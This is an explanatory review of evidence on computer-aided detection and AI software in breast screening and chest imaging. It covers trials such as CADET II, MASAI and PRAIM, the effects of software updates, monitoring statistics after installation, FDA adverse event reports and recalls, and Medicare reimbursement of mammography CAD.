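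Both studies used film, and many of the radiologists were new to the software. The consortium's 2015 analysis instead covered 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists read between 2003 and 2009, about four fifths of them with CAD. Sensitivity was 85.3% with CAD and 87.3% without, specificity was 91.6% and 91.4%, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results. The 2007 study had found more recalls with CAD, but in this analysis the recall rate was 8.7% with CAD and 9.1% without. Radiologists had perhaps learned to ignore the marks by then, which would explain why the harm disappeared and CAD still brought no benefit.

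In a 2015 study, 107 radiologists read some mammograms with CAD and some without, and their sensitivity was 83.3% with it and 89.6% without. This fits the experiments in which readers overlooked cancers that the software had left unmarked. But half of these radiologists used CAD for at least 93% of their mammograms, so the comparison depends on the small and possibly unusual set they read without it. In the full data, 83% of the mammograms read with CAD came from white women, compared with 49% of those read without it. The researchers adjusted for race and age, but they could not rule out that radiologists used CAD more often on difficult images, and they advised caution about the result.

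### More cancers confined to the ducts

Radiologists found more ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) when they used CAD. DCIS is cancer that has not spread beyond a milk duct, and only some cases would become invasive if left untreated. In the 2007 study, DCIS rose from 28% to 37% of detected cancers after the seven facilities installed ImageChecker. In the 2015 study, radiologists found 1.2 cases of DCIS per 1,000 mammograms with CAD and 0.9 without, but they found invasive cancers at similar rates.

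*Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019) describes two studies of older women insured by Medicare. Fenton's group followed 163,099 women and linked CAD to more diagnoses of ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS) and to finding invasive cancers at an earlier stage, but not to more invasive cancer overall. Killelea and colleagues found no clinically significant change in stage as CAD use spread.

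The software's design probably explains this pattern. DCIS often shows up as a cluster of microcalcifications, which the filters and counting rules found much more reliably than masses or distortions. The software therefore helped radiologists most with DCIS, the type of cancer for which the benefit of earlier detection is least certain.

### One reader with CAD against two readers

CAD did better in a British trial, CADET II. *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008) reports the trial, which randomly assigned 31,057 women at three English centres to double reading, single reading with CAD, or both, in the ratio 1:1:28. Nearly all the women had their films read both ways, and the main result comes from them.

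Double reading found 199 of the 227 cancers in that group (87.7%), and single reading with CAD found 198 (87.2%). The recall rate was 3.4% with double reading and 3.9% with CAD, a small but statistically significant difference. If the 227 are all the cancers that at least one method found, then both methods found 170, double reading alone found 29, and single reading with CAD alone found 28, so the methods disagreed about 57 women. The percentages would also overstate sensitivity, because they would leave out cancers that both methods missed.

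The English and American results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies made different comparisons. American researchers compared single readers with and without CAD. The English trial compared a single reader using CAD with two readers, and had no group with a single reader without CAD. To conclude from the trial that the software helped, one must assume that two readers find more cancers than one, which other research supports well. If a single reader in the English centres would have done nearly as well as two, a single reader with CAD could have matched two readers even if CAD added almost nothing.

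Working habits may also have mattered. English readers recalled about 3% of women, while American radiologists at the seven facilities recalled about 10% before they had CAD. Readers who recall few women have had more practice at dismissing harmless findings, and so perhaps at dismissing CAD marks on them. The relative rise in recalls was about 15% in England and 31% at the American facilities. The English readers also knew they were in a trial.

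One reader using CAD matched two readers but was not cheaper. An economic analysis of 31,057 women by Masud and colleagues found that replacing the second reader with CAD added £227 per 1,000 women in high-volume units and £590 in low-volume ones. Equipment, training and the extra tests for recalled women cost more than was saved on reading time.

### MASAI: a randomised trial in Sweden

The strongest evidence on trained networks comes from MASAI, a trial in Sweden's screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial's main result.

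According to Lund University, where many of the researchers work, the software gave each examination a risk score that determined whether one radiologist or two would read it, and marked suspicious areas for those readers. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* (2025) reports that about 90% of the examinations in the AI group went to a single reader. If nine women in ten need one reading and the tenth needs two, the average is 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, a cut of 45%, which is close to the 44% the trial measured.

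The researchers first published an interim safety analysis of 80,033 women. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that with AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it. This difference was not quite statistically significant, but the full trial gave a clearer result.

| | With AI | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers detected per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
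| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers larger than 2 cm or more advanced | 38 | 48 |

The trial's main outcome, the interval cancer rate, was 12% lower with AI, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% lower to 18% higher, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept AI as no worse than double reading if the interval excluded a rise of 20% or more, which it narrowly did. The trial therefore showed that having one reader instead of two for most mammograms did not lead to many more missed cancers, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

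If automation bias made the single readers of low-risk mammograms search less carefully, the effect was too small to produce a clear excess of interval cancers.

The rise in sensitivity looks like stronger evidence, since chance is an unlikely explanation (p = 0.031). But the trial calculated sensitivity from the cancers it knew about:

sensitivity = detected at screening / (detected at screening + interval cancers)

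Sensitivity is 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%, with AI and 5.0 / (5.0 + 1.76), or about 74%, with double reading. If the interval cancer rate in the AI group had been 1.76 as well, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%. About two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from detecting more cancers at screening, and a third from fewer interval cancers. Detecting extra cancers that would never have harmed the woman also raises sensitivity.

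### The German programme

Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women screened under everyday conditions at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. In this study, called PRAIM, 119 radiologists chose for each examination whether to use Vara, a commercial viewer with AI. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one of its two readers had used it. Some of the researchers work for the company that makes Vara.

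Vara tagged the least suspicious examinations as "normal" in the reading list. It also had what the company calls a safety net. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the software rated it highly suspicious, an alert showed the suspicious place and prompted the radiologist to reconsider.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women with AI, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3 without, a difference that could be due to chance.

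Before the adjustment, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0, and the AI group had the higher recall rate, 44.5 per 1,000 against 38.4. The researchers learned during the study that some radiologists read the examinations tagged "normal" in Vara and then switched to their usual viewer for the rest, partly because Vara at first had no synchronised zoom. This put too many of the women likely to have cancer in the group without AI. To correct for this, the researchers gave the most weight to examinations that were equally likely to end up in either group, given who read them and how the software had tagged them.

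As a check, they repeated the analysis with a pretend intervention that should have had no effect. It produced a difference of 0.8%, with a confidence interval from −9.9% to 11.6%. They took this as a sign that no bias remained, but with an interval that wide, the check could have missed a bias more than half the size of the measured benefit.

The alert counts do not depend on that adjustment. Vara displayed 2,233 alerts in the AI group. Radiologists accepted 1,077, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses, or 0.8 per 1,000 women. That is close to the adjusted gain of 1.0, but in a double-reading programme the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204 cancers. Radiologists rejected the remaining 1,156 alerts, and only follow-up will show how many of those women had cancer.

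The tag "normal" was also usually right. In the AI group, radiologists sent 8,032 of the tagged examinations to a consensus conference anyway and recalled 1,905 of the women, of whom 20 had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read the tagged examinations, the reading workload would have fallen by 57% and recalls by 15%, and radiologists would still have found about 17% more cancers than without AI. That 17% excludes any cancers that the software tagged as normal and the radiologists also missed, which will appear later as interval cancers.

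### Other studies of trained networks

*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* (Ciurescu, Buciu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 26 studies published up to the end of 2025. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD trial, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. In AI-STREAM, a study in a Korean programme where one radiologist reads each mammogram, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.01 without it, with no significant change in recalls.

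Software can also act as a third reader, which saves no work because two radiologists still read every exam. In ScreenTrustCAD, two radiologists plus the software found more cancers than the radiologists alone, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026). Eisemann and colleagues describe a study by Ng and colleagues in which a similar arrangement found additional cancers, most of them aggressive.

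Programmes have also compared results before and after installing AI. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 women, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%, and the reading workload fell by a third. In a Spanish programme, recalls rose by 13%. Ciurescu and colleagues suggest that the direction of change depends on the triage threshold and on what happens when the software and a radiologist disagree.

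A meta-analysis pooled the five non-randomised comparisons, including the German one, and found a 22% rise in cancer detection. For ScreenTrustCAD, AI-STREAM and MASAI together, it found a 13% rise, with a confidence interval from a 17% fall to a 55% rise. It concludes that confounding probably inflates the non-randomised results. That may be true, but this comparison is weak evidence for it, because MASAI, the only randomised trial of the three, found a 29% rise. The average is lower because it combines MASAI with two studies that used the software for different jobs.

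| Study | What the researchers compared | Cancers detected | Recalls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenton's group, 2007 | One reader, before and after CAD | 4.15 → 4.20 per 1,000 | 10.1% → 13.2% |
| US consortium, 2015 | One reader, without and with CAD | 4.1 → 4.1 per 1,000 | 9.1% → 8.7% |
| CADET II, 2008 | Two readers → one reader with CAD | 87.7% → 87.2% of the cancers | 3.4% → 3.9% |
| ScreenTrustCAD | Two readers → one reader plus AI | 4% more | 4% fewer |
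| AI-STREAM | One reader, without and with AI | 5.01 → 5.70 per 1,000 | No significant change |
| MASAI | Two readers → one or two readers with AI | 5.0 → 6.4 per 1,000 | 8% more, not significant |
| PRAIM | Two readers, without and with AI | 5.7 → 6.7 per 1,000 | 3.8% → 3.7% |

### What changed between the generations

The newer results are better, but the algorithm, the way clinics use it and the setting all changed at once, since most recent studies took place in European programmes with double reading. No study changed one of these factors while holding the others fixed.

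CADET II and ScreenTrustCAD allow the closest comparison of older and newer software, because both trials compared one radiologist plus a computer with two radiologists. In CADET II, which tested the older software, the radiologist and computer found about as many cancers as two radiologists but recalled about 15% more women. In ScreenTrustCAD, they found slightly more cancers and recalled 4% fewer women. The computer's role differed, however. CAD advised a reader in the English trial, while the software in the Swedish trial made its own assessment, which radiologists then discussed. The English trial also used film.

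Film cannot be the main explanation, though, because the 2015 American study used digital images and found no benefit from CAD. The order of reading cannot be the main explanation either, because the German alerts appeared only after the radiologist had formed an opinion, much as the FDA had required of ImageChecker.

The number of false alarms is a more likely explanation, because people can take an alert seriously when it is rare and often right. At its balanced setting, ImageChecker made about 1,500 false marks per 1,000 healthy women. Vara interrupted the radiologists with about nine alerts per 1,000 women. One Vara alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, whereas about one MammoReader mark in 430 was on a cancer.

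Trained networks are also much better at recognising normal examinations. At its strictest setting, ImageChecker left 48% of healthy women without a mark but also left 12% of cancer cases without one. Vara tagged 57% of all examinations as normal, including only 45 of the 2,881 cancers that doctors found, or 1.6%. The difference is large, although the two tests used different cases and the Vara count leaves out interval cancers.

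This makes the new workflow possible, because a programme can send most women to a single reader only if the software seldom classes a cancer as low risk. With ImageChecker, fewer than half of the examinations would have moved to a single reader, and they would have included about one in eight cancers. The algorithm therefore probably accounts for most of the extra detection, and the workflow for the saved labour. Using CAD as a second look could only add work. In a small study that Masud and colleagues describe, reviewing the marks lengthened reading time by 19%.

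Double reading helps by filtering out false alarms. In Germany, radiologists accepted 1,077 alerts, then dismissed about half at the consensus conference and recalled 541 women. An American radiologist reading alone has no such conference, so a wrongly accepted mark leads straight to a recall. The Korean radiologists also read alone, yet they found more cancers without recalling significantly more women. American clinics could perhaps benefit in the same way, but one study in one country is weak evidence for that.

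### Chest X-rays and lung nodules

Success in breast screening is weak evidence that software for the chest helps patients. Fujifilm's reader study counted nodules, most of which are harmless, and the Singapore study of chest X-rays measured how quickly radiologists finished their reports. Software could do well on both measures without helping any patients. To show whether it helps them, a trial has to count lung cancers by stage, as well as unnecessary scans and biopsies.

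Such a trial also needs to be large, because a small one can easily fail to show a benefit from software that works. Only 72 of the 5,235 patients in Maiter's comparison of seven products had a visible lung cancer. Suppose a trial had two groups of 5,235 patients, each with 72 visible cancers, and radiologists found 70% of the cancers unaided and 80% with the software (these rates are invented). The groups would differ by about seven detected cancers, and the trial would miss the benefit about seven times in ten.

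If a trial found no benefit from one product, that would also be poor evidence against another, because the seven products that Maiter and colleagues tested differed widely in sensitivity.

### Deaths and overdiagnosis

None of these breast screening studies measured whether fewer women died of breast cancer, and trials of this size could not do so. MASAI's control group had about 360 cancers, including interval cancers. Suppose that 15% of those women would die of the disease within ten years and that AI would prevent one in ten of these deaths. The control group would have 54 deaths and the AI group about five fewer, but chance alone typically makes two such counts differ by about ten. Under these assumptions, a trial would need nearly 3 million women to detect the difference reliably.

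Researchers therefore rely on interval cancers, which tend to be more dangerous than those found at screening. They are a reasonable but imperfect substitute, because finding a cancer earlier does not always change the patient's outcome.

Overdiagnosis, the detection of a cancer that would never have caused symptoms, is even harder to measure, because an overdiagnosed woman is treated and does well, just like a woman whose life screening saved. It can be detected only by comparing groups of women. In MASAI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women with AI, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Without AI, the other 1.2 would have been found at the next screening, years later, or never. If AI only found them earlier, women in the AI group should have fewer cancers in later rounds, and the difference in total cancers between the groups should disappear. If it never does,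 some of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* (2026), a position paper by an expert panel, notes that most of the extra cancers found in MASAI were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, and takes this as a sign of real benefit. Sensitivity in the trial rose for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, which supports the panel's view. But small invasive cancers include slow-growing ones, so their size alone does not establish a benefit.

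The German figures are less reassuring. Of the one extra cancer per 1,000 women, about 0.6 was DCIS and 0.4 invasive, and the rise in invasive cancers could be chance. Radiologists found 30% more grade 1 invasive cancers, which look the least aggressive under the microscope, and 29% fewer grade 3 cancers, which look the most aggressive. Finding more DCIS may help, since DCIS removed today cannot become an invasive cancer later. But the early CAD products also found more DCIS without finding more invasive cancer, and the Medicare study by Killelea's group found no clinically significant change in the stage at diagnosis. Eisemann and colleagues say that two to three years of follow-up will show whether the extra detection leads to fewer interval cancers and fewer cancers at the next screening.

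Ciurescu and colleagues searched the trial registries in August 2026 and found six evaluations that had enrolled women but not yet reported results. These include randomised trials of 150,000 women in Norway, 400,000 in the United States and 8,000 in Czechia. The American trial may matter most for clinics where one radiologist reads each mammogram. Ciurescu and colleagues argue that future trials should be large enough to measure interval cancers as the main outcome, because the number of cancers found at screening does not show whether finding them saved lives or led to unnecessary diagnoses.

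## After installation: updates, monitoring and incident reports

The Swedish screening trial MASAI tested version 1.7 of Transpara, made by ScreenPoint Medical. The company released version 2.1 for clinical use in December 2024, so a programme that adopts Transpara now will probably run software that the trial did not test. Such updates are common. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices authorised by the FDA had gone through software updates.

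A product's surroundings also change. A hospital replaces a detector or upgrades a scanner's software. Its patients change when it starts taking referrals from another clinic. New radiologists arrive after the training sessions are over, and experienced ones learn which marks they can usually dismiss. Any of these changes can make a product perform differently than it did in testing, even if the product stays the same.

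### One product, two versions

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, measured the effect of an update by running Transpara 1.7 and 2.1 on the same 117,709 mammograms, taken at two Norwegian centres between 2009 and 2018. Transpara scores each examination from 1 to 10, where 10 means high risk. Two radiologists had originally read each mammogram without AI.

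| | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| All examinations scored 10 | 10.1% | 10.7% |
| Cancers found at screening, scored 10 | 642 of 737 (87.1%) | 689 of 737 (93.5%) |
| Interval cancers, scored 10 | 90 of 200 (45.0%) | 89 of 200 (44.5%) |
| Recalled women without cancer, scored 10 | 774 of 3,071 (25.2%) | 963 of 3,071 (31.4%) |
| AUC, counting both kinds of cancer | 0.908 | 0.928 |

The new version is better overall, but the extra cancers it gave a score of 10 are all ones that radiologists had found by themselves. It did no better on interval cancers, which the radiologists had missed or which grew later. It also agreed more often with the radiologists' false alarms.

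Many women's scores changed in ways that the totals do not show. Among the 200 interval cancers, 23 scores rose to 10 and 24 fell below 10. Among the 737 cancers found at screening, 58 scores rose to 10 and 11 fell below it. In three of those 11, both radiologists had rated the finding as at least moderately suspicious. MammoReader's digitiser test showed the same pattern, with gains and losses that almost cancelled out.

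The update's effect on an old threshold depends on where the threshold lies. In MASAI, one radiologist read examinations that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10. Under that rule, the new version would send about five more women per 1,000 to a second reader, and the number of screen-detected cancers left to a single reader would fall from 95 to 48. The update would be worse for a programme that relaxed its reading only for women who scored 1. Version 1.7 gave that score to 12.2% of examinations and version 2.1 gave it to 9.0%, so the programme would immediately lose about a quarter of its saving in reading work.

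Radiologists used to version 1.7 would have to relearn part of the scale. A score of 10 means much the same as before, since about 5.5% of women with that score had a cancer found at screening with either version. A lower score is more reassuring than it was, but only about the cancers that radiologists find anyway. The number of interval cancers with scores below 10 was 110 with the old version and 111 with the new one, so the update's greater accuracy is not a good reason to read low-scoring images faster.

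All the images came from one model of Siemens machine, so the two versions could differ by more or less on other machines. Larsen and colleagues also did not check whether the marks were in the right place.

Updates can also change what the output covers. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product that its developer updated in months 9 and 15 of a monitoring period. The first update added fibrocystic changes, a harmless kind of lumpiness, to the list of findings. The second added thickened skin and inverted nipples and replaced the network's architecture. Accuracy improved slightly after month 9. The software did not check for thickened skin until the second update, so only after that did the lack of a mark mean that it had checked and detected none.

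### Why a loss of sensitivity is so hard to see

A site that screens 5,000 women a year sees about 25 cancers. If it estimates a rate p from n cases, the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error, is

standard error = √[p(1 − p) / n]

The standard error is 6.5 percentage points for a sensitivity of 88% measured on 25 cancers, and 0.4 points for a flag rate of 10% measured on 5,000 women. The table shows how long the site would need to notice a harmful change in each. These times are calculated for a site that knows the old rate exactly, wants an 80% chance of noticing the change, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

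| | Flag rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Normal value | 10% | 88% |
| Standard error after one year | 0.4 points | 6.5 points |
| Harmful change | Rises to 13% | Falls to 78% |
| Cases needed to notice it | 670 women | 78 cancers |
| Time needed | 7 weeks | Just over 3 years |

Three years is an optimistic estimate, because some of the cancers that the software missed will only be found as interval cancers, up to two or three years after the mammogram. By then the vendor may have replaced that version.

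The flag rate does not measure sensitivity. If the software marked 19 or 20 of the 25 cancers instead of 22, the site's 500 flags a year would fall by only two or three. The flag rate gives early warning only because faults that affect the scores of cancers, such as a change in image processing, usually affect the scores of healthy women too.

Hospitals can monitor such a rate with statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that sets limits on normal variation and treats anything outside them as a fault to investigate. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*, an interview study, describes a proposal by Feng and colleagues to use this method. The limits are usually three standard errors above and below the normal rate. For this site's monthly flag rate, with about 417 women a month, they are 5.6% and 14.4%.

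Limits this wide produce few false alarms, but a lasting rise to 13% would stay inside them in most months. A running total catches it sooner. Each month the site adds the amount by which the flag rate exceeds some allowance, here 11.5%, and resets the total to zero if it goes negative:

new total = max(0, old total + this month's rate − 11.5)

Suppose the monthly rates are 13.2%, 12.6% and 13.9%. None exceeds the 14.4% limit, but the running total climbs from 1.7 to 2.8 to 5.2. An alarm set at 3.7 would go off in the third month, and false alarms would be about as rare as with the simple limits.

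Monitoring each machine separately makes it easier to find the cause of a change but slows detection. If the 5,000 women are spread evenly over five machines, a rise to 13% on one of them takes about eight months to detect. A site could detect a larger jump, like Mia's in Scotland from roughly 10% to 30%, on a single machine within about a week.

An alarm can occur when nothing is wrong with the system, because the flag rate also rises if the women attending are older or more of them have disease. To find the cause, somebody has to check the whole distribution of scores, the dates of recent upgrades and a sample of the flagged images.

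### Silent running and comparison with reports

The best time to measure a product at a new site is before anyone uses it. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting* (2026), guidance for British hospitals, gives the example of an audit of software that looks for pneumothorax. At first the software runs without showing clinicians its results. A program searches the radiologists' reports for the word "pneumothorax", leaving out phrases such as "no pneumothorax", and compares the findings with the software's results. An expert then reviews the cases where the two disagree.

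The audit also yields an "enhanced detection rate", the share of confirmed cases that only the software caught. Suppose that 100 patients have a pneumothorax. The radiologists and the software both find 75 of them, the radiologists alone find 15, the software alone finds 5, and nobody finds the last 5. The audit would count 95 cases and give an enhanced detection rate of 5 / 95, or 5.3%. It would put the software's sensitivity at 80 / 95, or 84%, when the true figure is 80%. Because this kind of audit leaves out cases that both miss, it overstates the software's performance, most of all on subtle cases that are hard for everyone.

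The comparison gets weaker once the software is in use, because the radiologists see its output before they sign. Some of them will follow it when it is wrong, as the experiments on automation bias found, so disagreements could become rarer even as the software gets worse. The College suggests that a hospital tracking trends can skip the expert review as long as it always uses the same method. That is true if only the software changes, but the radiologists change too. It is safer to have someone read a small sample without seeing the output, or to use other evidence, such as a later CT scan or a biopsy.

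The College says, for example, that a hospital should investigate if its rate of disagreement on pneumothorax rises from 3% to 8% over two audits. Chance could easily produce that rise with 100 cases in each audit, but is unlikely to with 400. The College leaves sample sizes to the hospitals.

In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitors radiology algorithms, and note that few such reports exist. The clinic has put 17 of its own algorithms into use since 2019.

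### Registries

Pooling data across hospitals helps with small numbers. Twenty sites with 5,000 women each would have 500 cancers a year between them, which cuts the standard error of sensitivity from 6.5 percentage points for one site to 1.5 for the group. If all 20 installed the same faulty update, they would reach the 78 cancers needed to detect the fault in about two months, though interval cancers would still take years to appear. But if the fault affected only one site, the pooled sensitivity would fall by only half a point, so a registry needs to be able to break its figures down by site, scanner and software version.

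The American College of Radiology runs a registry called Assess-AI, which compares each site's results with national benchmarks. In its comment to the FDA, the College calls it the first large-scale registry of its kind. The AI registry of Britain's Royal College of Radiologists is simpler and records which NHS trusts use which product, so that a hospital with a strange result can find others to ask.

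British providers also have to keep an inventory of software that helps interpret X-rays and other images made with ionising radiation. Since October 2024 the law has required them to list the product, its current version and the year they installed that version. The year alone is not precise enough for tracing faults. The researchers in Scotland could explain the jumps in the recall rate because they could match each one to the date of an upgrade on a particular machine.

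### What reaches the FDA's database

In the United States, manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain harmful events to the FDA, which publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that 215 of the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019 were about software-only devices.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI devices cleared by the FDA. A blood glucose meter and a laboratory machine that identifies microbes account for 594 of them. Two carry the main product code for triage software (CADt), and none carries the codes for the detection and diagnosis products that Harrison.ai's petition covered. Another 11 fall under a general code for image-processing software, which may include some CAD products, such as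 those for lung CT. The linking may have missed some reports, but two in 14 years is very few for software that hospitals run on emergency scans every day.

The reports are often incomplete. None of the 943 included the place where the event happened, 73% did not record whether the reporter was a health professional, and 32% had no date. The missing location is a serious gap for software whose performance depends on the scanner and the patients. According to the reports' text, neither of the two deaths in the set was linked to the device.

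Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an earlier review of 266 reports on machine-learning devices, most of them for imaging. About 16% of the reports described actual harm. In 218 reports, by far the largest group, the device had failed to capture data or had captured faulty data. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Only 28 reports concerned the processing itself, mostly wrong results from the algorithm. In 18, the user had made a mistake or used the device for something it could not do. More than half of these (10 of 18) involved harm to a patient, compared with 13% of the reports about device faults. In several of the 18, people having a heart attack had checked a home heart monitor that detects irregular rhythms and had seen the reassuring result "normal sinus rhythm".

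The problems people report are probably quite different from the problems that occur. A broken machine is obvious, and its owner wants it repaired. A missed finding may not count as a malfunction even when somebody discovers it. Software with a sensitivity of 88% is working as designed when it misses 12% of cancers. At 100 sites with 25 cancers each per year, it would leave 300 cancers unmarked annually, and no single miss would show that the software was broken. Babic and colleagues make the same point about probabilities. If software gives a healthy patient an 80% chance of disease, nobody can call that an error without knowing what happened to many patients with the same score.

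MAUDE also doesn't record how often each device is used, so a product with 100 reports may be safer than one with two. In March 2026 the FDA launched a single platform for analysing adverse event reports on everything it regulates, according to AuntMinnie. The platform should make the reports easier to search, but it will not include incidents that nobody reported.

### From fault to patient

A few cases show how a fault reaches somebody.

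In January 2019 a hospital patient had a HeartFlow analysis, which uses a CT scan of the heart's arteries to estimate whether a narrowing restricts blood flow. The result was negative. The patient later had serious chest pain, and doctors found that the result had been wrong and sent the patient for urgent catheterisation. HeartFlow traced the error to an analyst's mistake and found no fault in the software. Babic and colleagues argue that the report should therefore not count as an injury caused by the device. Although the distinction matters little to the patient, it matters for preventing similar errors, because retraining the network would not have prevented the analyst's mistake.

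The mammography reports mostly describe faults that staff notice at once, such as the machine stopping in the middle of an exposure or part of the breast being cut off at the edge of the image. Staff take the image again, and the woman receives a second dose of X-rays, which is a small harm. This happened to 19 women in the review of 266 reports.

A third case in the Royal College's guidance is hypothetical. A hospital uses triage software on head CT scans, and a child arrives with bleeding inside the skull. The radiographer notices a problem on the scan but says nothing, assuming that the software will move it up the queue. The software is not approved for children and does not flag the scan, so the report comes several hours late. The hospital then changes its system to put every child's head scan at the top of the list. Monitoring the software's accuracy would not reveal this kind of problem,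 because the delay comes from the radiographer relying on the software and not from a fault in the algorithm. The American College of Radiology warned in 2022 about a real tool that had failed to detect a bleed in a child, and a study cited by the Royal College found that for 41% of devices it was unclear whether they were suitable for children.

### Product recalls

When a fault is serious enough, the manufacturer withdraws or corrects the device, usually voluntarily. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found product recalls for 43 of 903 AI devices (4.8%) authorised up to August 2024, and for 30 of the 692 in radiology. Half of the product recalls came within 458 days of authorisation. The recall rate was 12.1% for devices that combine software with hardware and 2.1% for software alone.

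Other recall counts differ because they use different lists of devices and match devices to recalls in different ways. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* counted 113 product recalls for 40 devices, about three quarters of them for software problems. Radiology Business' *AI-enabled devices lacking validation data prior to FDA clearance* describes a study that found 182 recalls for 60 of 950 devices.

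Devices without a clinical performance study had more product recalls (7.8%) than devices with one (2.6%), but this is weaker evidence for better testing before sale than the raw figures suggest. When Ren and colleagues adjusted for other differences between the devices, such as whether they included hardware, the clearest remaining link was for devices with no information about a study. Their risk of recall was 1.39 times as high, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no effect.

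Of the 43 devices in the study with a product recall, 29 had no matching report in MAUDE, and 22 had no matching safety notice from European regulators either. The researchers matched devices by name and may have missed some reports. Even so, manufacturers seem to have learned of many faults in other ways, perhaps through their own testing or complaints that never became reports. The low rate for software alone could therefore mean that such products seldom fail or that people rarely find out about the failures.

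### Who is responsible

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, the law makes the manufacturer responsible for monitoring its product after sale. Hospitals are responsible for how they use it, and the radiologist is responsible for the report. *AI medical device post-market surveillance regulations*, recommendations by the European Society of Radiology, reports a survey in which only 29% of those who used AI devices considered themselves familiar with the rules.

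Some problems are hard to catch because knowledge is split between the hospital and its suppliers. When a hospital upgrades its mammography machines, the manufacturer knows what changed in the images but not which CAD product will read them. The CAD vendor knows its product but may never hear about the upgrade. Only the hospital knows about both the upgrade and the CAD product, and it usually has the least expertise in either. The Royal College therefore advises each hospital to name one person responsible for monitoring, to ask suppliers whether they retest after updates, and to get written confirmation of which patient groups a product is approved for. RSNA adds that vendors monitoring only their own product cannot see how it interacts with others in the same department.

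A hospital that finds a fault can restrict the product's use, retest it, go back to the earlier version, or switch it off, according to Sebin and Karaman Sebin. Going back requires the vendor to keep the earlier version available, which RSNA wants the FDA to require, along with a full history of changes. Mackenzie and colleagues warn that a hospital sometimes cannot reverse an upgrade to a mammography machine, even if the upgrade turns out to have spoiled the AI's results. The hospital then has to wait for a new threshold, as the services in London and Scotland did, or read mammograms without the software in the meantime.

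Radiologists can notice patterns, such as a sudden increase in marks on normal tissue, but this helps only if they have somewhere to report them and someone collates the reports. In Britain, they can report to the medicines and devices regulator without going through the vendor, but small American practices may have nobody to collate reports.

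## What commercial products have shown

American clinics kept using mammography CAD for years after studies had found no benefit, probably largely because of payment rules and because manufacturers built the software into their machines. The companies' own documents show how the product sold, what the companies promised and what happened to their businesses.

### From a $179,500 workstation to most American mammograms

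R2 Technology was founded in 1993 to commercialize CAD research from the University of Chicago. When the FDA approved its ImageChecker system in 1998, the list price was $179,500, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). R2 said that radiologists overlooked as many as 15% of breast cancers and that its software detected up to 85% of those. By those figures, the software would help radiologists find at most about 13 more of every 100 cancers, if they acted on every correct mark. Edward Sickles, who led breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called the product "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" and asked who would pay that much for it.

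Medicare, the US public insurer for older people, soon helped clinics pay for CAD. Congress mandated coverage in 2000, according to Health Imaging's *AIM*, and Medicare was paying by 2002. *CAD adoption up after Medicare coverage decision* (Nafziger, 2010) describes a study by Fenton's group of what followed. In 2003 Medicare paid $85.65 for a film mammogram and another $19.13 if the clinic used CAD. Fenton estimated that a clinic recovered the cost of its equipment after about 5,000 mammograms, and "everything after that would be money in the bank".

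Medicare paid $19.13 for every mammogram processed, whether or not the software helped find a cancer. At that rate, 5,000 mammograms bring in about $96,000, close to the installation cost of $100,000 or more given in MD+DI's *Do Unproven CAD Tools Get the Benefit of Reimbursement?* (2010). A clinic would have needed about 9,400 mammograms to cover R2's original list price.

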